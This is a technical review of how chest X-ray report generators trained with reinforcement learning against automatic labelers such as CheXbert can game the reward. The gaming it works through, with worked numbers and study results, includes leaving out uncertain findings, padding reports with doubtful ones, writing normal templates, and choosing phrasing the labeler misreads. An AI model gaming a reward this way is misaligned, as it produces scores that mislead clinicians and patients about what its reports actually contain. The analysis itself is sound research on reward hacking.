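# Goodhart effects when an automatic report labeler is the reward for generating radiology reports

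## Report labelers and how they are used as a reward

Developers usually train a model to generate radiology reports from medical images, most often chest X-rays, by having it imitate reports that radiologists wrote. Increasingly, they follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's reports and training makes high-scoring reports more likely. The score often comes from a report labeler, a program that reads a report and marks each finding on a fixed list as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. A generated report earns a high reward when its labels match those of the reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same image. This scoring is fast and takes no radiologist's time. But two reports can have the same labels when only one describes the image correctly, so a model can learn to raise its score without writing better reports.

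### What a chest X-ray report contains

A report typically has a findings section, which lists what the radiologist observed, and an impression, which sums up the diagnosis. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a short example. The findings begin "There is no focal consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax", meaning no patch of lung filled with fluid or pus, no fluid around the lungs, and no air between lung and chest wall. The radiologist then notes that the outline of the heart and central chest is normal, and that congestion in the lung's blood vessels has cleared since an earlier image. The impression includes "No pneumonia or pulmonary vascular congestion".

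Every clinical statement in that report concerns something absent, normal or resolved, which is ordinary. A doctor who orders an X-ray usually has particular diseases in mind, and the radiologist states negatives to show that they considered those diseases and did not find them. Most patients have none of these diseases, so positive findings are sparse compared with negatives, which recur across studies in much the same wording ("the lungs are clear" is one of the stock phrases Liu and colleagues mention).

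### From sentences to labels

Much of the later work builds on CheXpert, a labeler that Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote to label 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital using the existing reports. They chose 14 labels based on how often a condition appeared in reports and how much it mattered clinically. Twelve are abnormalities: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), lung opacity, lung lesion, edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural disease and fracture. The other two are "No Finding" and support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

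CheXpert is a rule-based labeler that searches the impression for phrases from a list radiologists compiled by hand. It then classifies each mention by sentence structure, checking for uncertainty, then negation, then uncertainty again. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Checking for uncertainty first prevents a negation rule for "exclude" from marking "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative. Finally, the program merges all mentions of a condition into one label, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, negative if all are negative, and blank if there are no mentions. "No Finding" is positive when no abnormality is labeled positive or uncertain.

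Irvin and colleagues show the result on a report from their collection:

| Wording in the report | Label |
|---|---|
| "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: negative |
| "diffuse reticular pattern" | Lung opacity: positive |
| "can be seen with an atypical infection" | Pneumonia: uncertain |
| "no focal consolidation" | Consolidation: negative |
| "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" | Pleural effusion: negative; pneumothorax: negative |
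| "old right rib fractures" | Fracture: positive |
| "mild degenerative changes in the lumbar spine" | None |

The other seven labels stay blank. No label covers the wear in the lower spine, and the fracture label doesn't record the fractures' side or age.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers use the same arithmetic to grade a labeler against a radiologist's labels and to grade a generated report against its reference. For one condition, let TP be the number of reports that correctly assert it, FP the number that assert it wrongly, and FN the number that miss it. Then

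$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

Micro F1 adds up TP, FP and FN over all 14 labels and computes one score. Macro F1 computes a score for each label and averages them. Suppose a test set has 400 effusions and 20 fractures, and a model reports every effusion correctly but never mentions a fracture. Over those two labels, its micro F1 is 0.98 and its macro F1 is 0.50. A model can therefore ignore a rare condition with almost no drop in micro F1.

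On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labeled, CheXpert's macro F1 was 0.948 for detecting mentions of a condition, 0.899 for negation and 0.770 for uncertainty. For uncertain lung opacity, its F1 was only 0.286.

### CheXbert

*CheXbert* (Smit, Jain et al., 2020) replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network. The researchers took a version of the language model BERT pretrained on biomedical text and gave it one output for each of the 14 labels. They trained it first to reproduce CheXpert's labels on about 190,000 reports, then on 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists, a quarter of which they set aside for choosing the best version. They doubled this smaller set by backtranslation, translating each report into German and back to obtain a paraphrase.

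The test used 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset that most of the field relies on, with 377,110 images from a Boston hospital. CheXbert reached an average F1 of 0.798, against 0.743 for CheXpert. One radiologist scored against another got 0.805, so on average CheXbert came close to human agreement. These scores measure the labeler's own performance on positive, negative and uncertain labels together, whereas "CheXbert F1" as a score for generated reports measures the agreement between the labels CheXbert extracts from two reports.

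CheXbert's scores vary widely by condition. It scored 0.940 on atelectasis, 0.928 on pneumothorax and 0.919 on pleural effusion, but 0.664 on lung lesion, 0.640 on "No Finding" and 0.534 on other pleural disease. Some of its gains over CheXpert came from wording that CheXpert's rules were not written to handle. For example, CheXpert marked a heart described as "slightly larger but still within normal range" as enlarged, and CheXbert did not.

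The most common label is blank, which means the report doesn't mention the finding. In the reports that Smit and colleagues used for the first round, 11 of the 14 categories were blank in more than half of the reports, and fracture was blank in 95%. Pneumonia was uncertain in 8.4% and positive in only 2.4%.

### Wider extractors

A fixed list of labels discards most of a report, and researchers have built tools that keep more of it. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) turns a report into a network of entities and relations. An entity is a body part or an observation, and each observation is marked as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation records that an observation is located at a body part, that one entity modifies another, or that one observation suggests another. Radiologists annotated 500 reports for training, and the resulting model reached a micro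 F1 of 0.94 on entities and 0.82 on relations in reports from the Boston hospital, and 0.91 and 0.73 in reports from Stanford. The lower relation score at Stanford probably reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the model, since the radiologist benchmark was 0.745 there and 0.947 in Boston. RadGraph F1, the score built on this tool, measures how much the entities and relations in a generated report overlap with those in the reference report.

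GREEN goes further and has a language model compare the two reports directly. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a smaller open model on its answers. The model counts the findings on which the reports match, and it counts six kinds of error: a false finding, a missing one, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier image that the reference does not contain, and the omission of one that it does. The score is

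$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}},$$

and zero when nothing matches. Five matches and two significant errors give 0.71.

Ostmeier and colleagues validated GREEN on 200 report pairs in which six radiologists had counted the errors. GREEN correlated with the radiologists' totals at 0.63, compared with 0.47 for RadGraph. Its count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by 1.02 on average, while the radiologists differed from one another by 0.83. That is respectable, but a miscount of one error is large for a report with only a few findings.

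### One training step

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model receives an image and learns to predict each next word of the radiologist's reference report. According to *RadHiera* (2025), this stage produces fluent text in the right style but does not optimise clinical measures. For example, dropping the "no" before "pneumothorax" reverses the meaning but counts as only one wrong word among many.

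Reinforcement learning scores the whole report instead. With GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and a label score as the reward, one step runs as follows. The model receives an image and writes several different reports, choosing its words with some randomness. The labeler extracts labels from each of them and from the reference report. A formula such as micro F1 turns each comparison into a reward. The algorithm then asks how each report did relative to the others for the same image. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of report $i$ is

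$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four reports with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 have advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the words of the best report more likely and those of the worst less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems. The method uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network that the older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) uses to predict the reward.

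In the basic method, every word in a report receives the same advantage, so a careless sentence becomes more likely along with the sentence next to it that earned the label. If all the reports sampled for an image get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal.

The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual form subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those it had after supervised fine-tuning:

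$$R' = R - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. PPO-based systems often subtract the penalty from the reward in this way, while GRPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), normally puts it directly in the training loss. The penalty is meant to stop the model from sacrificing readable language for reward. It does little for accuracy, because a false sentence adds almost nothing to the penalty if the starting model also gives it a high probability.

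In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) ran 300 training steps with $\beta$ set to 0.01, sampling eight reports for each of 512 images per step. That comes to about 1.2 million reports, far more than a panel of radiologists could grade.

Reinforcement learning performs poorly when supervised fine-tuning is skipped. In *EditGRPO*, Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters and obtained a CheXbert micro F1 of 0.138 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.514 for supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces, and this model often produced generic statements that there was no finding.

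### Label rewards in current use

Liu and colleagues used agreement between CheXpert labels as a reward in 2019, calling it Clinically Coherent Reward. Recent systems mostly use CheXbert. In *CLARIFID*, Lee, Yoon and Lim (2025) used the CheXbert micro F1 of the impression as the only clinical reward. They trained with PPO, four sampled reports per study and a penalty strength of 0.05. Reinforcement learning raised the F1 of the impression on their test set from 0.416 to 0.479, as measured by the same labeler used for the reward.

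Others combine the label score with other terms. Zhang and colleagues add CheXbert micro F1 to RadGraph F1 and a third text metric, and Gundersen and colleagues use a composite that includes the similarity of CheXbert's internal representations of the generated and reference reports. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives more weight to the words that most influence CheXbert's predictions instead of treating all words equally, which ties the model even more closely to one labeler. For chest CT, *Astra* (2026) compares a reward from the labeler RadBERT with three alternatives and finds that the choice strongly affects the result. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) applies CheXbert rewards to both the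 model's written reasoning and its final report, alongside rewards for RadGraph overlap and for locating the right anatomy.

*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its factual reward on RadGraph F1 instead of labels, and makes that reward depend on whether the model has located the anatomical regions correctly.

### Three gaps between the labels and the patient

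The labeler compares one text with another without using the image, so a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct observation. Even when radiologists wrote the reports, the labels don't always match what the X-ray shows. Irvin and colleagues checked CheXpert's labels on 500 studies against the majority view of five radiologists who had looked at the images. When every uncertain label was counted as correct, the labels did about as well as individual radiologists on most of the five conditions tested, but when every uncertain label was counted as wrong, they did worse than an image classifier on all five. The labels' measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on how uncertain wording is interpreted. For example, when a report offered atelectasis and consolidation as alternatives, CheXpert marked both uncertain, while the radiologists looking at the image often decided that atelectasis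 was present and consolidation was not.

**The list of findings is fixed.** Smit and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test CheXbert on conditions outside its 14 labels. A model whose reward comes only from those labels receives no extra reward for mentioning a worn spine, placing an effusion on the correct side, or judging its size. RadGraph and GREEN narrow this gap but have their own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues found that RadGraph is sensitive to exact phrasing.

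**The reference report may be incomplete.** Huang and colleagues had a radiologist grade reports for 100 MIMIC-CXR cases without knowing their source. The radiologist judged that 81% of the original reports needed at most minor edits, and rated the originals 3.88 out of 5 on average. This is one reader's opinion, and the originals still rated higher than the reports from all three models. But when a reference omits a visible finding, a model that correctly reports it is given a false positive.

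The labels can also differ between sections of the same report. Lee and colleagues compared the findings and impression sections of real MIMIC-CXR reports and found that, on average, the findings contained only 57% of the conditions that CheXbert marked positive in the impression. This figure may understate the overlap, because their formula gives zero to a study whose impression has no positive label. Some of the mismatch is legitimate, since a radiologist may describe an opacity in the findings and call it pneumonia only in the impression. Still, the content that earns a high reward depends on which section is labeled.

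### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, which Keith Hoskin later reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and distinguishes four outcomes that this version does not. As optimisation proceeds, the measure may stay informative while the true goal reaches its maximum. The measure may stop being informative while the goal still reaches its maximum, which the paper calls benign. The goal may also stall below its maximum (weak) or fall to its minimum (strong). The paper's proofs concern measures pushed towards extreme values, so they do not apply directly to F1, which cannot exceed 1. The distinction is still relevant, because a label score can lose its connection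 with report quality while the reports are still improving.

The classic experiment on language models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimised against imperfect copies of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. That paper uses "over-optimisation" in a strict sense, for the stretch where true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

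Report generation has no gold score, and CheXbert's measured accuracy is a poor substitute for one. Smit and colleagues measured CheXbert's score of 0.798 on sentences that radiologists had written for other doctors. During reinforcement learning, CheXbert grades generated sentences that have become common because it scored them well, and it could be considerably less accurate on those.

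## What a label score pays for, worked out in numbers

A model could game the reward even if the labeler never misread a sentence. The formula that turns labels into a reward also determines how probable a finding must be before reporting it raises the expected reward, and this threshold varies widely between formulas. Some formulas favor leaving out findings to which the model assigns a moderate probability, while others favor adding findings it rates as unlikely. These incentives can be calculated before anyone trains a model.

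### The Clinically Coherent Reward

Liu and colleagues designed their reward to stop an older kind of gaming. Earlier systems optimised word overlap with the reference report. When the reference reads "no pleural effusion", Liu and colleagues point out, an overlap score rates "mild pleural effusion" above an empty string, although the sentence is false. Their Clinically Coherent Reward compares disease states instead. For each condition $t$, CheXpert gives a label $l_t(Z)$ to the generated report $Z$ and a label $l_t(Z^*)$ to the reference report $Z^*$. The reward is

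$$r(Z,Z^*)=\sum_t\ \sum_{s\in\{+,-\}} p(s\mid l_t(Z))\;p(s\mid l_t(Z^*)),$$

where $s$ is the state of the disease, present or absent. The inner sum is the chance that the two reports agree on the condition, if one draws a disease state from each label separately.

To use the formula, one has to decide how likely the disease is under each label. Liu and colleagues set the probability to 1 for a positive label and to 0.5 for an uncertain one. For both "negative" and "not mentioned" they set it to 0. Their argument is that these diseases are rare to begin with, so a report that denies a disease or passes over it makes the disease rarer still. Leaving uncertain mentions aside, each condition then pays as follows:

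| Generated report | Reference positive | Reference negative | Reference silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not mentioned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom two rows are identical, so a model that drops every "no pneumothorax" from its reports loses nothing.

Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, point out that writing "no pleural effusion" documents an absence, while not mentioning effusion establishes neither presence nor absence. The reward treats these two cases the same, which affects a large share of reports. In the Stanford reports that Smit and colleagues tabulated, pneumothorax was negative in 25% and unmentioned in 64%.

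Vosoughi and colleagues trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray, and a separate language model then judged a report sentence using only the checklist. During training, a program entered every unmentioned finding as absent, so the model earned the same reward whether it listed an absence or skipped it. Before training, the model listed 10.4 findings on average. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9, as one would expect when listing absences doesn't affect the reward. Without this step, language models differed in how they interpreted omitted findings. When a sentence denied a finding that the checklist omitted, and the patient's label agreed with the denial, one language model accepted the sentence 1% of the time and another 97%. Entering the absences raised acceptance to at least 97% for all but one of the eight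 models, but it also raised their acceptance of false denials to about 90% or more.

The assumption that a finding is rare fits fracture, which was positive in 4% of the Stanford reports, much better than it fits lung opacity, which was positive in 49%.

### Why a model should stay silent below one half

Let $q$ be the probability, given everything the model can see in the image, that the reference report is positive for a finding. Reporting the finding earns $q$ on average. Denying it or leaving it out earns $1-q$. Reporting therefore pays only when

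$$q > 1-q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q>\tfrac12 .$$

Liu and colleagues subtract a separate baseline for each condition, which shifts both options by the same amount and so doesn't change the threshold.

For a finding with 5% prevalence, permanent silence earns 0.95 per study. A model that learned to recognise the finding perfectly would earn 1, so all the skill in the world is worth 0.05. Partial skill can be worth less than nothing. Suppose a model catches 60% of the true cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other patients. It earns

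$$0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.95=0.9325,$$

which is less than the 0.95 it would get by never mentioning the finding. A radiologist might well want that model's help, since it finds more than half of the cases. The reward pushes it towards silence, because only 39% of its positive reports are correct.

The same holds when accuracy is averaged over all conditions. Liu and colleagues included a baseline that declares every patient free of disease, and it scored 0.828 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.911 on Open-I, a smaller collection from Indiana University. They attributed their trained model's low recall to a reward that optimises for accuracy, and the payoff table supports that explanation.

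A threshold of one half is the right rule if a missed finding and a false alarm do equal harm. Few doctors would accept that assumption for a possible pneumothorax, and Liu and colleagues note that screening calls for high recall. But the reward contains no term for the harm of a missed finding.

### F1 sets a lower bar

F1 does not count correct negatives, so a model gets no credit for staying silent. The 60% detector scores 0.47 and the silent model scores zero.

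The best threshold for F1 has a neat form. Let $A$ be the number of positive labels in the reference reports and $C$ the number of positive labels in the generated ones. Since $A=TP+FN$ and $C=TP+FP$,

$$F1=\frac{2\,TP}{A+C}.$$

Now let the model report one more finding, which is correct with probability $q$. On average the numerator rises by $2q$, and the denominator rises by 1 whether or not the finding is correct. A fraction increases when the ratio of what is added on top to what is added below exceeds the fraction's current value. So the extra finding raises F1 when

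$$2q>F1,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q>\frac{F1}{2}.$$

If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this general result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* by comparing the F1 from labeling a narrow band of scores positive with the F1 from labeling it negative. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same threshold by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above one half, and it is always lower for an imperfect model.

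At an F1 of 0.57, a model raises its expected score by reporting any finding with a probability above about 29%. An F1 of 0.57 is realistic for current systems, since the best CheXbert micro F1 that Zhang and colleagues obtained on MIMIC-CXR was 0.559. With the same model and image, a finding with a probability of 35% would be left out under the accuracy reward but reported under F1, and nearly two in three such reports would be wrong.

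The threshold also depends on the other patients. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 should be called positive if it is the most likely case in its batch. If there are many other cases, all with a probability of 0.5, the threshold is about one third and the same case should be called negative. A radiologist would not base one patient's report on how hard the day's other images were.

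**Macro F1 rewards detecting rare findings much more than micro F1 does.** The best reporting threshold under micro F1 is the same for every label, here 29%. A model that can't recognise fractures gives each patient a probability near the base rate of a few percent, so it scores best by never reporting a fracture. Learning to recognise fractures would barely raise this pooled score, but catching every fracture instead of none adds 0.071 to macro F1 over 14 labels.

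Under macro F1, each label has its own optimal threshold, equal to half of that label's F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the model can't predict a label, the best policy is to assert it for everyone. At 5% prevalence, this yields an F1 of 0.095, while never asserting the label yields zero. The researchers saw this over-prediction in a system that assigned subject headings to biomedical articles. After they tuned it for macro F1, it predicted several very rare headings, including "Platypus", for more than a third of the test documents.

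Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, tested the effect of the formula on radiology models without retraining them. They drew 32 reports per image from each of 13 model configurations, counted each report that asserted a finding as a vote for it, and set the number of votes a finding needed. One rule required a simple majority, which resembles the one-half rule for accuracy. The others used the threshold that gave the best macro F1 or micro F1 on development data. On MIMIC-CXR, tuning for macro F1 raised macro F1 by 0.064 over majority voting and left micro F1 almost unchanged. On IU-Xray, where most patients are normal, it raised macro F1 by 0.055 and cut micro F1 by 0.142. In a related test on IU-Xray, the macro objective increased the number of asserted findings, which they traced to label thresholds close to zero. The models' reports were the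 same throughout, so only the scoring rule caused these changes.

Some designers give rare findings more weight, as Huang and colleagues do by weighting their CheXbert F1 according to how common each observation is. A model can then raise its score more by learning to detect a rare finding such as a fracture, but the certainty it needs before reporting one does not necessarily fall. If the weight multiplies hits, misses and false alarms alike, reporting an extra finding with weight $w$ and probability $q$ of being present adds $2wq$ to the numerator on average and $w$ to the denominator, so the weight cancels in the ratio of the two.

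### When each report gets its own F1

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each report, so most systems can't use the F1 of a whole test set. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* uses the CheXbert F1 of one sampled report as the main part of its reward, which is equivalent to that report's micro F1. Macro F1 works poorly on a single report. A perfect report with two positive labels would score only 2/14 under the usual software settings, because the 12 labels that appear in neither the generated nor the reference report count as zero. Zhang and colleagues chose micro F1 because they found macro F1 too sparse.

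Per-report F1 has a gap in its definition. If neither report has a positive label, then TP, FP and FN are all zero and F1 is zero divided by zero. The documentation of scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a standard Python function, gives 0 as the default value and lets the user choose 1 or exclude the case. The choice matters a great deal when the reference has no positive label:

- With the value 0, a correct silent report earns 0. So does a report full of false alarms, because it has no hits. Inventing disease in a healthy patient costs nothing.
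- With the value 1, the silent report earns full marks, and a single false alarm takes them all away.

Under the default, a model that is unsure whether a patient is healthy should always report something, since silence can never earn anything.

How often a reference is empty depends on the list of labels. RadEval's evaluation script, *f1chexbert.py*, converts "negative" and "not mentioned" to 0, and "positive" and "uncertain" to 1. It scores all 14 labels, including "No Finding", and also a subset of five common conditions that excludes "No Finding". A normal study always has an empty reference on the subset, but on the full list it usually has one positive label, "No Finding". The full reference can still be empty when the only abnormality is not on the list. Smit and colleagues note that CheXbert can leave all 14 labels blank in that case.

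**The "No Finding" label can reward a normal template even when the patient is probably ill.** A stock report that denies every abnormality gets an F1 of 1 on each normal study, because it gets that one label right, and 0 on each abnormal study. In Liu and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test data, 15,677 of 69,031 cases carried the label, so a model that wrote the template for every case would average about 0.23. That is a poor score overall, but the template can still be the best choice for an individual image. Suppose the model puts the chance of a normal study at 45%, of an effusion alone at 30% and of atelectasis alone at 25%. The template scores 0.45 on average, and reporting only the effusion scores 0.30. Reporting both findings scores two thirds whenever either is present, which averages 0.37.

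Zhang and colleagues describe the same incentive and argue that a model can maximise its expected reward with a generic "No abnormality" statement because normal studies vastly outnumber abnormal ones. By the count above, this isn't true of MIMIC-CXR as a whole. But the statement can still maximise expected reward if it is more likely to match than any particular list of abnormalities, and abnormalities come in many combinations.

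Once a report names one abnormality, the sums change. Let the model report a finding with probability $e$ and consider adding another, independent one with probability $q$. Reporting only the first earns

$$e\left(1-\tfrac{q}{3}\right),$$

since the report scores 1 if the first finding is the only one and 2/3 if both are present. Reporting both earns

$$eq+\tfrac23\,e(1-q)+\tfrac23\,q(1-e).$$

Adding the second finding raises the expected F1 when $q>e/2$, where $e$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the first and second findings. If the model is certain of the first finding, the second needs a probability above 50%. If the first is a coin toss, the second needs only more than 25%. Per-report F1 therefore gives the strongest incentive to add findings when the report's contents are already doubtful.

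The training results in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* are consistent with a lower threshold for reporting findings. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a recall of 0.386 and a precision of 0.441. With F1 as the only reward, recall rose to 0.617 and precision to 0.486. Reporting more findings would normally have lowered precision, so the model must also have improved at matching CheXbert's labels. Still, recall rose much more than precision, whereas an accuracy reward would have favoured precision. The paper also reports that in 35.5% of the groups of reports sampled for an image, every report received the same reward, either 0 or 1, so those groups gave no training signal.

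### One patient under three scores

An invented patient, a 75-year-old man, has an X-ray after a fall. The model assigns a positive reference label a probability of 80% for pleural effusion, 35% for atelectasis, 5% for fracture and zero for everything else. It treats the labels as independent. There are four candidate reports.

The table gives accuracy as the average payoff over the 13 conditions in Liu and colleagues' reward. It gives micro F1 as the report's contribution to the F1 of a large test set that scores 0.57. By the argument above, that contribution is proportional to $2h-0.57c$, apart from a term that is the same for every report, where $h$ is the expected number of correct positive labels and $c$ is the number asserted. Both F1 columns include "No Finding".

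| Findings reported | Accuracy | Contribution to micro F1 | Per-report F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal template) | 0.908 | −0.32 | 0.12 |
| Effusion | **0.954** | 1.03 | **0.70** |
| Effusion and atelectasis | 0.931 | **1.16** | 0.67 |
| Effusion, atelectasis and fracture | 0.862 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Reporting the effusion alone gives the higher expected accuracy, because atelectasis is less likely than not. Adding atelectasis raises expected micro F1, because its 35% probability exceeds the 28.5% threshold. Expected per-report F1 is higher with the effusion alone, because the threshold for adding atelectasis is half of the effusion's 80% probability, or 40%. If the model had been only 60% sure of the effusion, that threshold would have been 30%, and reporting both findings would have given the higher expected per-report F1.

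The normal template probably misses an effusion, but its accuracy is within 0.05 of the best because the ten conditions nobody suspects dominate that score. Checking for a fracture may well be the reason for the X-ray. All three scores favour not reporting one, which is reasonable at a probability of 5%. But none of them rewards the model for stating that the ribs show no fracture, which the doctor who ordered the image would want to know.

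### What labeler errors add

So far the labeler has read every sentence correctly. Real labelers make mistakes that depend on wording, which the model controls. The model can therefore learn to use phrases that the labeler misreads in ways that raise the reward, whereas random errors would only add noise.

Suppose the labeler recognises a positive statement with probability $s$ and otherwise treats the finding as unmentioned. Under the accuracy reward, reporting the finding then earns

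$$sq+(1-s)(1-q).$$

When the finding is right 80% of the time ($q=0.8$), a phrase that the labeler recognises 80% of the time scores 0.68, and one that it recognises 95% of the time scores 0.77. Rewording the sentence therefore raises the score by 0.09. Keeping the weaker phrase but reading the image well enough to be right 90% of the time raises it by only 0.06. Rewording is probably also much easier to learn.

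Loch, Messina and colleagues (2024) show the effect of wording in real systems in *iHealth-Chile-3&2 at RRG24*. In their systems, an image classifier decided which findings were present and a simple program wrote a fixed sentence for each decision. With the same classifier decisions, four different sets of sentences gave CheXbert F1 scores ranging from 27.2 to 29.4 out of 100. Another of their classifiers had a micro F1 of 0.491 on MIMIC-CXR when they compared its decisions directly with CheXpert's labels. After the program turned those decisions into reports, the score was 0.510 when CheXpert labeled the reports and 0.430 when CheXbert did. Loch and colleagues suspect that CheXbert missed some of the findings in their template sentences. Part of the difference may also arise because changing the labeler changes the labels of the reference reports.

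A labeler can also mislabel the reference report, and the reward then favors a model that reproduces the error. Smit and colleagues found that CheXpert labeled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as positive for fracture. If a radiologist wrote that sentence, a model rewarded for matching CheXpert's labels would earn credit for copying it or for inventing a fracture, and would lose credit for denying the fracture in wording that CheXpert labels correctly.

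On a normal study, the per-report F1 depends entirely on "No Finding", one of the labels that CheXbert extracts least accurately. Two equally accurate normal reports can therefore score 1 and 0 because they are phrased differently, and GRPO will make the phrasing that scored 1 more common.

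## Leaving findings out

When a model is rewarded for accuracy, it gets a higher reward on average by leaving out any finding that is less likely than not. Liu and colleagues trained a model on such a reward in 2019, and their results show how much it left out. Reports shrank more drastically under a reward based on RadGraph F1.

### Training on CheXpert agreement

The 2019 system uses one network to encode the image, another to pick a topic for each sentence, and a third to write the words. Liu and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the findings sections of MIMIC-CXR reports, then used reinforcement learning to make three versions that differed only in the reward. The first used CIDEr, a score for word overlap with the reference report. The second used the label-based Clinically Coherent Reward. The third combined them, with the label term weighted ten times as heavily. They also used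 CheXpert, the labeler behind the reward, to evaluate the finished reports.

| Reward | Accuracy | Micro precision | Micro recall | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | 0.834 | 0.419 | 0.360 | 0.209 |
| Labels | 0.868 | 0.634 | 0.227 | 0.126 |
| Both | 0.867 | 0.586 | 0.237 | 0.134 |

Declaring every patient free of disease scores 0.828 for accuracy, and the text-overlap version barely beat that. The label reward added 3.4 percentage points. The precision and recall figures imply that, for every 100 positive labels in the reference reports, the text-overlap version asserted about 86 and got 36 right, while the label-reward version asserted about 36 and got 23 right. The label-reward version therefore made 37 fewer false alarms but correctly reported 13 fewer findings, a drop of about a third. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so the net result is 24 fewer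 errors, which accounts for essentially all of the improvement.

F1 would have ranked the two versions the other way round, since the same figures give a micro F1 of 0.387 for the text-overlap version and 0.334 for the label-reward version. The label reward removed a net 50 or so assertions, of which 13, or roughly one in four, were correct. Removing assertions raises the accuracy reward if fewer than half of them are correct, but it lowers an F1 of 0.387 if more than 19% are.

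The label-reward version has a precision of zero for lung lesion, pneumonia, other pleural disease and fracture. Liu and colleagues enter zero when a model never asserts a label, yet those four labels are positive 9,417 times in the test data. The text-overlap version also has four zeros, for cardiomegaly, lung lesion, other pleural disease and fracture. TieNet, an older system that Liu and colleagues rebuilt and trained without reinforcement learning, has zeros for the last three, so these models probably could not report lesions, other pleural disease or fractures whatever the reward.

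The text-overlap version did report pneumonia, but over nine in ten of its pneumonia statements were wrong. Training on the label reward evidently made the model stop reporting pneumonia. This training also had some benefit, since the label-reward version reported cardiomegaly, one of the most common findings, with a precision of 0.678. The version trained on both rewards reported pneumonia but never edema or consolidation, even though edema is more than twice as common as pneumonia in these data.

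The model still reported pneumothorax and consolidation, with a precision of about 0.04 for each, although its reward would have been higher if it had never mentioned either. Longer or more effective training on the same reward might therefore have lowered recall further.

The comparison supports Liu and colleagues' view that the reward caused the poor recall. The two versions trained with the label reward have the lowest micro recall of the models they tested, and all the text-generating models used the same decoding method. The comparison lacks a score for their own model before reinforcement learning, so the drop is relative to another version, not to an earlier stage of the same model.

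A co-author who had practised as a clinician read a sample of the reports. The version trained on both rewards usually described effusions, atelectasis and enlarged hearts correctly where TieNet missed some of them. Both systems did badly on lung lesions, tubes and lines, and neither described most of the findings in the images. The sample was too small for Liu and colleagues to say which system was better.

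### Training on RadGraph F1

Gundersen and colleagues provide the before-and-after comparison that the 2019 experiment lacks. They took an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on radiologists' reports and used GRPO to train a separate copy on each of four rewards. The rewards were RadGraph F1; BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context; GLEU, which measures overlap between short word sequences; and RadCliQ, a weighted mix of RadGraph F1, text similarity and the similarity of CheXbert's internal representations. Scores below are out of 100.

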